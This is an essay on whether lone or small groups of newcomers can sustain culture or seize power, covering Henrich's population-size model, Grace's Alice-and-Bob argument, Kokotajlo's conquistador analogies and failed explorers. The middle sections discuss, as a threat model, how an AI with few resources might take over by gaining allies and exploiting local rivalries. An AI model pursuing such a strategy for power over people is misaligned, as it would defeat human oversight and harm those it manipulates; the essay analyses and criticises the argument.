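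For forty years the Polar Inuit remembered kayaks and bows but could not make them. A time-displaced person who remembers what a lathe looks like is in much the same position. The Baffin Islanders were no cleverer than their hosts, but they brought great benefits because they knew how to make kayaks and bows, and they came as a group to people who lived much as they did.

Tasmania is a larger and more disputed case. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, and the archaeologist Rhys Jones argued that its technology slowly declined until Europeans arrived. Henrich offered an explanation in 2004. Suppose that each learner copies the most skilled person of the older generation. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few learners, through talent or luck, equal or surpass their teacher. A large population will usually contain such a learner, whereas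 a small one may not, and then its best person is a little worse than the last generation's best. If α is the average loss in copying, β measures how widely the results vary, and N is the number of people in the pool, average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where ln N is the natural logarithm of N. Skill declines if the total is negative. To take invented figures, a craft for which α is seven times β needs a pool of about 620 people to survive. If α is eight times β, it needs about 1,700. Harder crafts need many more people.

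Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, criticised both the model and the evidence. The link between population size and skill disappears if everyone learns from their parents, as studies of small-scale societies suggest children mostly do, or if people copy whatever is most common. Learners can also make up for the loss of a gifted teacher by practising more. Declining skill need not lead to simpler tools. If a community's nets bring in 90 fish a day where they once brought in 100, people may well go on using nets, especially if there are fewer people to feed. Leiden University's *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016) adds that the Tasmanian record itself conflicts with such models. By one account, the Tasmanians gave up simple bone tools but went on making more complex things, including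 canoes, clothes and stone tools.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied later that year in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. They agreed that nothing accumulates if people learn only from their parents, but said that if learners copy the best person even some of the time, change is slower and the critical population size stays the same. They also argued that the studies Vaesen and colleagues rely on show people learning first from their parents and then from anyone who is noticeably better, as Aka foragers in central Africa learn from great hunters. They left Tasmania for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on it.

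The anthropologist Dwight Read had earlier objected that some small populations maintain very complex technologies. The Inuit of King William Island, who lived in small groups and made elaborate bows, seem to be an example. Henrich and colleagues answer this kind of objection by saying that the relevant population is everyone who shares information, which can be much larger than a camp or a language group. That is reasonable, and it would help explain why the isolated Polar Inuit lost tools that better-connected Inuit kept. But it also makes the theory harder to refute, because nobody can count the people who shared information in a vanished society, and a defender can always suppose there were more of them.

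Comparisons between living or recently documented societies give mixed results. In studies that Henrich cited to Harvard Magazine, larger, more populous Pacific islands had more complex traditional tools. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found the same pattern among 40 farming and herding peoples, although Collard later joined the theory's critics. According to a review quoted in *Expanding the causal menu*, however, more than two-thirds of all tests have failed to support the population-size hypothesis. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicts toolkit complexity better than population density does, and people seem to make elaborate tools where a failed hunt could kill them.

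Laboratory experiments can hold such conditions constant. In 2013 Maxime Derex and three co-authors had volunteers play a computer game in groups of two, four, eight or sixteen. The players learned to build a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, then could watch one another and try to improve their tools. Larger groups lost less of what they had learned, made improvements more often, and were more likely to retain both tools. Henrich and colleagues cite this as a "Tasmanian effect" produced in the laboratory. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture in animals, humans and machines* describes another experiment, in which people who could learn from five others did markedly better over successive generations at tasks such as tying complex knots than people who could learn from only one.

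*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports a contrary result from an experiment with paper planes. Planes flew further over the generations when each newcomer saw one earlier design, but not when newcomers saw two or four. The extra designs may have overloaded their memory. People working entirely alone improved about as much as those who saw one design, so trial and error probably accounted for most of the improvement. However, a paper plane is simple enough for one person to master, and the cultural niche hypothesis is about things too complex for that.

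In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) compared people with simple computer programs that learned by fixed rules. They found that human reasoning contributed a good deal to innovation, but groups still produced more complex virtual objects than any isolated person could in the same time. Large, partly connected populations did best. In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) explain that when everyone is in contact with everyone else, a mediocre solution can spread before anyone perfects a better one. They also report that, in American records from 1880 to 1940, people with the same surname took out more patents when they lived in more diverse counties.

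The dispute is about whether a few thousand people keep a culture going less well than tens of thousands do, and how much contact with neighbours makes up the difference. No one in the dispute suggests that one person could keep a culture going alone.

### Alice, Bob and everyone else

Katja Grace (2022) applies similar reasoning to individuals in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, though she had not read Henrich's book, which she thought was the standard reference. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, a present-day American of average intelligence. Fetching a single pot of water could take Alice a whole day of hard work, whereas Bob can buy drinks shipped from other continents, as well as furniture, electronics and information. Grace writes that much of Bob's power probably came from intelligence, but from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between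 her time and his. She thinks unaided human-level intelligence produces close to nothing in one lifetime, and "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes."

Knowledge is only part of the difference between Alice and Bob. Bob does not need to know how to grow coffee, build a ship or refine fuel, and he doesn't know, but he can manage as long as he has a job, a bank account and millions of strangers who will do their part without having met him. The most coordination Alice sees might be an occasional meeting of several tribes. Grace leaves open whether banking and instant messaging count as inventions, and so as products of intelligence. Either way, they work only for people who belong to a society that has them. She adds that a person can use more or less of a society's power depending on whether others will employ, pay and listen to them, and on whether they are a citizen.

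The comparison is good evidence that intelligence is not enough for power over nature. It is weaker evidence about power over people, since Alice could easily have more influence over her band than Bob has over anyone. It also doesn't show what Bob could do in Alice's world. He would bring some of his society's knowledge but none of its coordination, and after a lifetime of buying tap water, he may be worse than Alice at collecting it. To influence her band, he would first have to learn its rules from others. Henrich notes that a would-be manipulator must master the local kinship ties, marriage customs and manners before exploiting them.

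Grace's other example is the Manhattan Project, which took about 100,000 people several years to build the first atomic bombs. John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant mathematicians of the century, joined the project, but that did not make it a small job. Grace allows that a few people may have saved a great deal of labour, though she suspects they were mostly running things rather than doing science. A traveller twice as clever as any of them would still need most of the 100,000 people.

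The AI researcher François Chollet goes further, arguing that much of intelligence itself lies outside the head, in language, books and tools. On this view, a person cut off from civilisation would lose some of the ability to reason as well as the means to act. Henrich and Muthukrishna similarly describe counting systems and fractions as tools for thinking that people get from their culture. If so, intelligence is hard to separate from carried knowledge, which helps the traveller, who would lose the library but keep long division and the habit of testing one thing at a time. Chollet also observes that the individuals who changed history rarely did so by intelligence alone. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, discussing Chollet's essay, agrees and mentions William James Sidis, a prodigy who entered Harvard at eleven and later worked in minor clerical jobs. Sidis is only one case, so his life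 is weak evidence for the general claim. Barak disagrees with Chollet about progress, which he thinks keeps accelerating because each generation uses its discoveries to make more.

David Chapman's *Better without AI* adds a more recent case to the argument from the long wait before farming. Chapman claims that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that the industrial revolution almost certainly did not result from any rise in innate intelligence. The first claim goes too far, as the extinctions that followed the arrival of early foragers suggest. The second is much stronger. Human brains can hardly have changed between 1700 and 1900, but people became able to do far more with iron, coal and steam. Innate intelligence that stayed the same cannot explain this change. The change may still have depended on it, since chimpanzees lived through the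 same two centuries and did not industrialize.

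## The case that a small lead and local allies are enough

A time traveller to the year 1200 could not start the industrial revolution alone, but might not have to in order to rule, because neighbouring kings would lack industrial technology too. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher known for his forecasts, thinks the traveller would only need to get slightly ahead of the nearest rivals, win control of one region, and use its people to win the next. He thinks only the best troops would need better weapons. He defended this view in the comments under Katja Grace's post about a traveller to 1200, drawing mostly on the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early sixteenth century. He had described those conquests earlier the same year in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*.

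In a June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described military takeover as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey. The would-be ruler has to offer a better "Schelling point" than the rival claimants, which means a choice that people settle on because each expects the others to do the same. The ruler does not have to beat every rival at once. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, and some rivals change sides without a fight. Kokotajlo was arguing against the view that an AI with few resources would need godlike powers to take over the world because it would have to be stronger than everyone else combined.

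On this view, losing one's own society matters much less than the cultural niche hypothesis suggests. The locals already have a culture, with its own farmers, smiths and soldiers, so the traveller would not have to keep one going alone.

### Three conquests

Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in the spring of 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. His expedition was illegal, and he destroyed his ships so his men could not turn back. The Aztec empire had several million people, and more than 200,000 of them lived in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. On the way there, Cortés fought some of the local peoples and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. The emperor, Moctezuma, warily let him into the city. Cortés took him hostage in his own palace and ruled through him for several months.

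The Spanish governor of Cuba then sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him. Cortés marched to the coast, defeated it in a surprise attack and took the survivors into his own army. While he was away, the men he had left in Tenochtitlan massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. Cortés returned and was besieged along with his men. Moctezuma died, and in the summer of 1520 the Spaniards fought their way out at night with heavy losses. They took refuge in Tlaxcala, an independent state that had long been at war with the Aztecs.

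To take an island city, Cortés needed control of the lake around it. His shipbuilder, Martín López, directed the Tlaxcalans in building 13 small warships, using parts saved from the ships that Cortés had destroyed. Thousands of porters carried the pieces over the mountains to the lake. By the figures in the AI Impacts essay, which Kokotajlo took from Wikipedia, Cortés began the final siege in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannon and between 80,000 and 200,000 Indigenous warriors, who made up about 99% of his soldiers. The Aztecs had 80,000 to 300,000 warriors and 400 boats. The city fell in August, 28 months after Cortés reached the mainland.

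López's ships show how much one newcomer's skill can achieve when thousands of local people supply the labour. Kokotajlo pointed out to Grace that a ship is far more complicated than a bicycle. But López was a trained shipbuilder rather than someone working from a rough memory of a ship, and he already had the most important components. The Spaniards also improvised a trebuchet during the siege, but its first stone flew straight up and landed on it.

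Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The empire was much bigger than the Aztecs', but it had just suffered an epidemic and a civil war between two brothers. Pizarro claimed to come in peace, so the winner, Atahualpa, let him approach. Pizarro's men ambushed the emperor's retinue with gunfire and seized him. Pizarro gave orders through his hostage for months, then killed him and allied with some of the Inca generals to take the capital, Cuzco, which he reached in about a year. A puppet emperor, Manco Inca, later escaped and raised a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but failed to recapture Cuzco. The Spaniards, who also fought a civil war among themselves, did not fully control the region until 1572.

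In 1506 Afonso de Albuquerque helped the king of Portugal plan the capture of the main ports of the Indian Ocean, which Portuguese ships had reached only eight years before. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and he got more reinforcements from home than Cortés or Pizarro did. He also used local troops to fight and to garrison the ports he took. He captured Goa in 1510 and Malacca, a city-state with a much larger army than his, in 1511. In several battles his enemies also had more cannon than he did. His attack on Aden, which guarded the entrance to the Red Sea, failed in 1513, so Kokotajlo is too generous in writing that Afonso had completed the plan by that year.

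Kokotajlo denies that he picked convenient examples. He knew about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that there would be a similar conqueror from the same time and place, and found Afonso that morning. He argues that three such men from one corner of Europe in one generation can hardly be a coincidence. But anyone who searches for another successful conqueror is likely to find one, and a fair test would also count the expeditions that failed. When someone asked about failed expeditions after his talk, Kokotajlo guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved or otherwise died. He added that this nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro too.

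In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had beaten on the coast, led about 300 men into Florida. Only four of them reached Mexico, eight years later. They had much the same horses, steel and guns as Cortés's men, but Florida had no emperor to take hostage and no capital full of stored food. A small force could get much further in a country where someone had already organised millions of people to pay tribute and obey orders.

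### Weapons and experience

Kokotajlo thinks technology was a large part of the explanation but not all of it. Many Spaniards died in battle. Their early guns took about two minutes to reload, so they fought mostly with swords. Their armour was good, but many exchanged it for the Aztecs' padded cloth, which was more comfortable and almost as protective.

After publishing the essay, Kokotajlo wrote down predictions about the causes of the conquests and checked them against William Prescott's nineteenth-century histories. He had expected steel armour to matter most in Mexico, but ended up ranking horses first, then armour, steel weapons and guns. He now thought López's ships, which he had left off his list, were extremely important and perhaps necessary. In Peru ships did not matter, and guns mattered less than in Mexico.

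Kokotajlo also imagines that Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it expertly, and gone home. He doubts that they would have taken over Mexico, even though they would have known the country much better than Cortés did. He concludes that the conquerors must have had something besides equipment, and suggests it was skill in strategy and diplomacy. They seemed to know when they could break a promise, which outrages people would put up with, and how to talk their way out of a hopeless position.

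The thought experiment rests only on intuition, and it changes more than the commander's skill. Five hundred armed Tlaxcalans would have belonged to one side in an old war, and their neighbours might have been afraid to strengthen them. Cortés was an outsider, which may have made it easier for rival cities to join him.

Kokotajlo attributes the conquerors' skill mainly to experience, not to being cleverer than the people they defeated, because so many exceptional minds are unlikely to have come from one small region at once. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands and several Caribbean islands, and the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports and building forts around Africa. Pizarro could not read, but he talked to Cortés before setting out and used the same tactic of kidnapping the emperor. Atahualpa had heard nothing of what happened in Mexico. The Aztecs had excellent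 scouts, who reported on Cortés from his first landing, but they had to learn what cavalry and cannon could do by losing battles. They never fully mastered using pikes against horsemen, which Kokotajlo thinks was their best defence.

If he is right, the conquests are evidence for the value of the knowledge the conquerors brought with them, but weak evidence about the value of intelligence. A modern traveller would have some of that knowledge from reading how Cortés and Pizarro won. But Pizarro had also spent decades in the Americas among soldiers, and he knew from practice how to lead frightened men in an ambush.

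### Epidemics

Matthew Barnett made the most serious objection to Kokotajlo's account in a comment on the essay. He argued that Old World diseases were the main reason the conquests succeeded. Europeans had some immunity to smallpox, measles and influenza after living with them for centuries, but nobody in the Americas had any. By some estimates these diseases eventually killed 90 to 95% of the population. In Mexico smallpox destroyed the Aztec army's chain of command. In Peru it killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which set off the civil war between Atahualpa and his brother. Barnett added that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although some African states had weapons no better than the Aztecs'. Africans already had immunity to these diseases, and Europeans died of malaria there until they had quinine.

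Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success, because people around the Indian Ocean had the same immunity as the Portuguese. He also argued that disease would not explain the other two conquests even if it had reduced the opponents' strength by 90%. If Cortés and Pizarro took over regions ten thousand times their size, they would still have defeated opponents a thousand times their size. Smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, including several leading Tlaxcalans.

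Barnett did not accept the arithmetic. He thought a civilisation that loses nine people in ten loses more than nine-tenths of its strength, because it also loses its commanders, officials and food supply, and may stop working altogether. He also pointed out that Afonso had mostly taken ports, not whole civilisations, as one would expect if Europeans could do no more than that without the help of disease.

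In Mexico, the timing supports Kokotajlo. Smallpox arrived in 1520, after Cortés had held Moctezuma captive for months. The 90 to 95% toll also built up through many epidemics over a century or more, so it doesn't measure the losses of the army Cortés faced in 1521. But Cortés's first period of rule ended in a revolt that nearly destroyed him, and he took Tenochtitlan for good only after the epidemic. In Peru the disease arrived before the conquest, so Barnett's case is stronger there. Kokotajlo once limited the lesson of his essay to "times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew that qualification after reading three books on the conquests. From Prescott he concluded that, without the disease, Cortés would have had at least a 10% chance of winning, and possibly more than 50%.

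Afonso is an awkward example for both of them. He shows that Europeans could win without an epidemic, but he had warships, a king's support and regular reinforcements, and he captured a chain of ports. His career is therefore weak evidence that a few hundred men could have taken over an empire without help from disease.

A modern traveller to medieval Europe could not count on help from disease. People there already lived with smallpox, and most people born since routine vaccination ended in the 1970s have no protection against it.

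### Whose victory it was

Professional historians have moved away from the story that a few Spaniards overthrew an empire. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Matthew Restall gives Indigenous allies a leading part, though he also counts disease and steel weapons among the causes. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk cited Restall's evidence that Mexico's peoples were often enemies, looked for allies against one another, and tried to counter whichever local power was strongest. On this reading, the Tlaxcalans were using Cortés at least as much as he was using them. They had been fighting the Aztecs for generations, and a few hundred Spaniards with horses and steel swords gave them a chance to win.

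The same commenter pointed out that for years after the conquest the Spaniards mostly ruled through the existing elites, and that direct Spanish control came much later. Tlaxcala had a favoured status. The Spaniards did not speak the local languages, and they took over the tribute and forced labour that the Aztecs had organised.

Another reader of Kokotajlo's posts went further, arguing that Europeans had not conquered these regions in the sense he meant. They had brought down two young and unpopular empires with local help, but did much worse against the Maya, who had no single ruler to capture. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697. In India the Portuguese became one minor power among many, and they achieved little in China or Japan. Kokotajlo answered that by this standard Alexander the Great had not conquered Persia either. He cared about when the locals lost their last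 real chance to drive the invaders out, even if the worst consequences took another century.

Kokotajlo's theory is compatible with much of this criticism, because he says that conquest works by winning allies. If Indigenous armies did most of the fighting, the newcomer needs fewer soldiers. But the newcomer also deserves less of the credit, and success depends more on finding a powerful people who already want to fight a hated neighbour. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler exploited the quarrels among the Spaniards to gain power, as Cortés exploited those among the Mexicans. He answers that superior cunning was part of the reason but not most of it, and he doesn't name the rest. Two likely reasons are that epidemics kept killing the allies who might have challenged the Spaniards, and that more Spaniards kept arriving by sea, whereas a person who arrives alone has no reinforcements.

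Cortés also claimed to speak for a great king across the sea, and Kokotajlo concedes that such claims may have been crucial in getting the Spaniards an audience with the emperors. Cortés needed interpreters too, and relied at first on an enslaved woman, Malintzin, and a shipwrecked Spaniard who had learned Maya.

### From one person to a hundred million

Kokotajlo agreed with Grace that one person would have a much harder time than Cortés, because a few hundred people know more between them, carry more equipment, look more impressive and are harder to kill. A single person would have to grow their following about a hundred-million-fold, or by eight powers of ten, to rule the world. Cortés, with his few hundred men, started two powers of ten ahead. Kokotajlo also thought that only someone with the right skills could do it, and compared this person to a Connecticut Yankee who had prepared well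 beforehand.

Doublings give a better sense of the pace. A following that starts with one person and doubles 27 times passes a hundred million, which was roughly a quarter of the world's population in 1200. With forty years to do it in, the pace needed depends on the starting number as follows:

| Starting number | Doublings to reach 100 million | Time for each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 18 months |
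| 24 | 22 | 22 months |
| 500 | 18 | 27 months |

Doubling every 18 months is not absurdly fast. Cortés went from about 500 men to between 80,000 and 200,000 in two years, doubling roughly every three months. But the new men came as whole armies under rulers who already commanded them, and they had their own reasons for marching on Tenochtitlan. Such growth comes in jumps, and the traveller's problem is to reach the point where a ruler with 10,000 soldiers thinks an alliance is worth having.

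The calculation also assumes that nothing goes badly wrong. If the traveller has a 90% chance of getting through each doubling without being killed, robbed or abandoned, the chance of getting through all 27 is about 6%, compared with 15% for the 18 doublings that someone with 500 companions would need. The 90% figure is invented and probably too high for the first few doublings. Cortés still had an army after losing hundreds of men on the night he fled Tenochtitlan, but a person alone would not survive a mistake of that kind.

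A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk gave the best reason to think a small advantage could still lead to great power, and Kokotajlo agreed completely. The richest people in the world have perhaps a million times as much money as an ordinary person, but they are not a million times cleverer, luckier or more hard-working. They were good enough to stay at the top of a business while it grew to reach most of its market. Conquest may work the same way. Once a leader is good enough for each victory to make the next one easier, the final size of the empire depends mainly on how many people there are to conquer.

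Someone else then asked why nobody had ever ruled the whole world. Kokotajlo replied that nobody has all the money either, although having money makes it easier to get more. Empires become harder to run as they grow, because messages take longer and the ruler's followers lose the common enemy that held them together. Another commenter claimed that large premodern empires tended to stop at about 60 million people, and that the Mongols, who reached about 110 million, split up within a generation. The limit can't be that firm, since China under the Song dynasty probably had about 100 million people around 1100. But the Song governed them through civil servants chosen by examination, a system that had taken centuries to develop. A traveller who tried to gain a hundred million followers in one lifetime would be attempting something even the largest states of the time could barely do.

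Delegation would cause trouble well before that. One of Grace's readers imagined a ruler who writes to a distant governor that morale needs to improve. Months later the ruler learns that the governor has put people's heads on poles at the city gate and is puzzled to be asked why. Other governors might sell the ruler's new weapons to an enemy or go to war with one another. European kings could at least send out men raised with their own ideas and loyalties, but the traveller would be the only person in the world with a modern upbringing. Kokotajlo accepted that these difficulties were real, but replied that colonial kings had faced them too and had still won. He did think a world empire would need writing, something like paper, and perhaps a printing press.

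### The best century to land in

Kokotajlo, a reader of Grace's blog, expected conquest to be harder the earlier it started, because transport was slower. He thought a lead over the neighbours was enough in any period, so someone who arrived in an earlier one would not have more inventions to work through.

His guess that the task would take about twenty years from 1700 looks very optimistic. To reach even a hundred million people in that time, the traveller would have to double their following every nine months from the day of arrival. By 1700 Europe's armies had muskets, artillery and professional engineers, so only a very good gunsmith could get ahead of them at all.

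Another of Grace's readers preferred an earlier start, among people who already worked metal, and pointed out that the traveller's lead in knowledge grows the further back they go. The reader also wanted iron, coal, good farmland, a harbour and enough peace that the traveller would not get stabbed within two weeks. The traveller would first befriend a strong ruler, who could supply money and soldiers and handle the politics that a "nerdy geek" could not. The reader thought Charlemagne would be a good choice if somebody could stop him from dividing his empire among his sons.

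The two of them are partly answering different questions. Starting at an earlier date makes it easier to get ahead in the first region but harder to reach the last. Someone who wants power in only one kingdom should therefore prefer the earlier date, while someone who wants to rule the world may find no date that suits both stages.

Grace's reader finally rejected Charlemagne in favour of fourteenth-century Venice or seventeenth-century Japan. Neither is obviously safe. The Black Death reached Venice in 1348 and killed about half the city. Japan's rulers closed the country to most foreigners in the 1630s, which would have kept the traveller's inventions from European rivals. But when a Portuguese embassy asked to resume trade in 1640, they beheaded 61 of its members.

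## Whether a clever newcomer could live off the land

Supporters of the cultural niche hypothesis, which credits human success to shared learning, expect even a very clever person to fail to survive alone in an unfamiliar landscape. Their favourite evidence comes from explorers who ran out of food in places where other people were living well. Boyd and colleagues call these cases the "lost European explorer experiment". The explorers lacked local knowledge, such as which plants were safe to eat and how to hunt there.

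### Three lost expeditions

Sir John Franklin sailed from England in May 1845 with two Royal Navy ships to find the Northwest Passage, the sea route around the top of North America. He had a hand-picked crew, a large library and food for three years. *Franklin expedition lead exposure* (Swanston, Varney and colleagues, 2018) gives the sequence of losses. Five men went home early, which left 129, and three died in the first winter. In September 1846 ice trapped the ships off King William Island, and over the next 19 months another 21 men died, including Franklin. The last 105 abandoned the ships in April 1848 and walked south, hoping to reach a trading post, but none survived. Inuit who met them or found their bodies described starving men, some of whom had turned to cannibalism. Yet the Netsilik Inuit, whose name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat", had lived in the area for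 centuries on seal, caribou and fish.

*The Evolution of Cultural Evolution* (Henrich and McElreath, 2003) tells the story of Robert Burke, who set out in 1860 to cross Australia from south to north. He left a base camp at Cooper's Creek, in the interior, with three companions, several camels, a horse and twelve weeks' food. They reached the north coast in eight weeks, but the journey back took longer. They ate their pack animals, and one man, Gray, died of illness and exhaustion. When the other three got back to the base camp, the support party had just left. They tried and failed to reach the nearest settlement, about 240 km away, and had to live off the land beside the creek.

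The Yantruwanta people who lived there had plenty of fish, and they made bread from the spores of nardoo, a water fern that is poisonous unless prepared properly. The explorers could not work out how to catch the fish or trap birds and rats. They made the bread without the full preparation, and grew weaker even though they seemed to be eating enough. Burke and Wills died a little over two months after leaving the base camp. The third man, King, survived because the Yantruwanta took him in until a search party came.

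In 1854 Lieutenant Isaac Strain led a party of 27 Americans into the rainforest of Darién, in Panama, to survey a canal route. Henrich describes them as experienced frontiersmen with ample supplies, but they ignored the advice of the local Cuna people and soon ran out of food. Their fishhook broke, and they could not make the hooks, spears, fish traps or canoes that the Cuna used every day. They fired guns to signal one another, but the high-pitched sound did not carry through the trees as the low beat of a Cuna drum does. They poisoned themselves with plants and a toad. Most survived for about two months on palm nuts, whose acid damaged their teeth. Six died of starvation or poisoning before a British survey team arrived with Cuna guides and canoes.

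Henrich thinks this case is especially telling because human ancestors had foraged in the tropics for about two million years, and because monkeys thrive in the same forest. But monkeys can live on leaves and unripe fruit that would make a person ill. The men were also beginners with a broken fishhook, so the survival of 21 out of 27 was not a bad result, though it was poor for a survey party.

### One Arctic winter

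The Arctic is harder because a newcomer needs many skills at once, including several just for clothing. The Central Inuit, who include the Netsilik, wore five layers on their feet in winter, some with the fur facing in and others with the fur facing out, and sewed their boots with a double stitch to keep them waterproof. Their parkas were bell-shaped to hold warm air, but let moisture escape when the wearer threw back the hood.

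Even these clothes were not enough in a storm, so people also needed a snow house. They cut the blocks with a serrated bone knife. They dug the entrance tunnel lower than the room so that less heat escaped. They hung skins inside the walls, which kept the room at 10 to 20 °C while the snow stayed near freezing.

To catch a seal, an Inuit hunter opened the ice over a breathing hole and sniffed to check that a seal still used it. He felt the shape of the hollow below with a curved antler probe to plan his thrust. When the seal came up, he drove in a harpoon whose head stayed in the animal, attached to a line of braided sinew. Each seal kept several holes open and a person alone could watch only one, so the Inuit hunted in teams to watch as many as they could.

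Most of these skills depend on the others. The lamp that melts ice for drinking water burns seal fat. Nobody can hunt seals in the dark for hours without good clothing, and the best clothing requires caribou skins from the autumn, which someone who arrived in November would have missed. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a newcomer needs six such skills and has a generous 80% chance of mastering each in time. If the chances are independent, the chance of mastering all six is 0.8^6, or about 26%.

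The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on King William Island from 1903. According to Boyd and colleagues, he went looking for the Netsilik, who taught him to make clothes from skins, catch seals and handle a dog sled. All seven men in his party left the island alive, and their ship became the first to complete the Northwest Passage. Amundsen also had far fewer men than Franklin and plenty of stores, so he could practise the new skills without starving when he failed. Teaching may therefore not be the only reason he succeeded, but his experience shows how quickly outsiders can learn from experts what they would be unlikely to invent.

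### How much the failures prove

Boyd and colleagues write that Franklin's men had two years to use their intelligence. In *Culture*, a post for the Leakey Foundation, Boyd adds that this was too short a time to acquire the necessary knowledge. But the men lived mostly on the ships' stores during those two years, and had little reason to learn to live as the Inuit did. Their three-year food supply would have lasted until about May 1848, a month after they left the ships. By the time they had to live off the land, they had weeks or months to learn how, and many were probably already ill.

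Franklin's party was also too large to live off the land. Hagen (2026) estimates in *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children* that an adult male hunter-gatherer uses about 2,581 kilocalories a day. At that rate, 105 men would need about 271,000 kilocalories a day, even without the extra work of hauling boats over ice. An antelope of about 100 kg, roughly the weight of a caribou, contains some 57,000 kilocalories, so the party would have had to kill nearly five such animals every day. The Netsilik lived in small groups and moved with the game. While Franklin's ships were stuck, John Rae of the Hudson's Bay Company wintered several hundred kilometres away with about a dozen men, living largely on caribou they shot. Rae had learned a good deal from Indigenous people, but he also had far fewer men to feed.

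Earlier researchers found so much lead in the remains of Franklin's sailors that many people blamed the solder on their food tins. Swanston and colleagues mapped the lead inside bones and teeth from the expedition and compared the bones with two from a Royal Navy cemetery in Antigua. They found no sign that the men had taken in unusually large amounts for the period, and concluded that lead did not play a pivotal part in their deaths.

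Scurvy, which comes from a lack of vitamin C, is harder to rule out. The expedition's bones show no clear signs of it, but new bone forms over the damage only when a patient starts to recover, so the bones of men who never began to recover might show no signs. Scurvy was common among Europeans who ate preserved food in the Arctic. *Skeletons in the permafrost* reports signs of it in 18 of 19 whalers buried on Svalbard, north of Norway. Scurvy is compatible with the cultural explanation, because the fresh meat that the Inuit ate would have prevented it. A modern traveller would have an advantage over Franklin, since most people now know that fresh food prevents scurvy, though fewer know that raw seal meat does.

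The three expeditions are also famous because they went wrong. Nobody has counted the parties that got lost, fed themselves and walked home, and the people who retell these stories mostly use them to argue that culture matters. None of the expeditions was a test of cleverer men against less clever ones. They are good evidence that ordinary intelligence cannot quickly replace local knowledge in a difficult place, but they don't show how much better an exceptionally intelligent person would have done.

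### People who survived alone

Alexander Selkirk, the Scottish sailor who helped inspire *Robinson Crusoe*, lived alone on an island off Chile from 1704 to 1709. He had quarrelled with his captain and gone ashore with a musket, gunpowder, a hatchet, a knife, a kettle and bedding. The island had a mild climate and no large predators, and earlier visitors had left goats and turnips, both of which had gone wild. When his gunpowder ran out, Selkirk learned to catch the goats by chasing them on foot. He was a shoemaker's son, and he sewed clothes from their skins using a nail as a needle.

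A Miskito man from Central America, whom English sailors called Will, had lived alone on the same island from 1681 to 1684. When his gunpowder ran out, he notched his knife to make a saw, cut up the gun barrel, and heated and hammered the pieces into harpoons and fishhooks. His improvisation is as good an example as any in the cognitive niche literature, but he had watched English smiths at work, came from a people known for their skill with harpoons, and started with iron that somebody else had smelted.

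Juana Maria, as priests named her, was the last inhabitant of San Nicolas Island, off California. She lived there for 18 years after a ship took the rest of her people away in 1835. Some accounts say a son was with her for part of that time. She built a hut from whale bones, made clothes from bird skins, and ate seal fat, shellfish and roots. She had few manufactured goods, but she had grown up on the island and knew how its people lived.

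Ada Blackjack is the best example of a newcomer who learned quickly. She was an Iñupiat seamstress from Alaska who had grown up largely in a mission town and did not know how to hunt. In 1921 she joined four men on an expedition to Wrangel Island, north of Siberia. In January 1923 three of them left to get help and disappeared, and the fourth, who had scurvy, died in June. Blackjack taught herself to trap foxes and shoot birds and seals, and survived until a ship came in August. But she had a rifle, traps, a tent and a stove, already knew how to sew skin clothing, and was alone for only about two months, in summer.

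Selkirk and Juana Maria show that one person can survive for years without companions. Selkirk had little local knowledge, but he had metal tools and an easy island. Juana Maria relied on a lifetime of local knowledge, with few metal tools. The time-displaced person has neither metal tools nor local knowledge. The known survivors are also a selected sample, because people who died alone on islands rarely became well known.

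### How long it takes to learn

Koster, McElreath and colleagues (2020) compiled the largest collection of hunting records so far in *The life history of human foraging*, with about 23,000 records from more than 1,800 people at 40 places. They used a statistical model to separate skill from differences in equipment and hours worked. The average hunter's skill peaked at 33. At 18 he had 89% of his maximum skill, and he did not fall below that level again until after 56. The average age at peak skill ranged from 24 in two communities to 45 in another, and some hunters had only half the skill of others in the same place.

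This curve is much flatter than Pinker's figures suggested. Earlier studies of the Aché, a people of Paraguay, found that hunting skill rose to a clear peak in middle age, but Koster and colleagues found no such peak in the average across all their sites.

Even the flatter curve should not encourage a newcomer much, because an 18-year-old with 89% of full skill has been learning from relatives since early childhood. *Foraging complexity and the evolution of childhood* (Pretelli, Ringen and Lew-Levy, 2022) covers those earlier years with data on 714 children and teenagers from 28 societies. Five-year-olds brought in about 20% as much as 20-year-olds, and ten-year-olds about half. Children quickly became good at collecting fruit, and somewhat later at fishing and gathering shellfish. Hunting took longest to learn, along with gathering tubers, which foragers have to find and dig out of hard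 ground.

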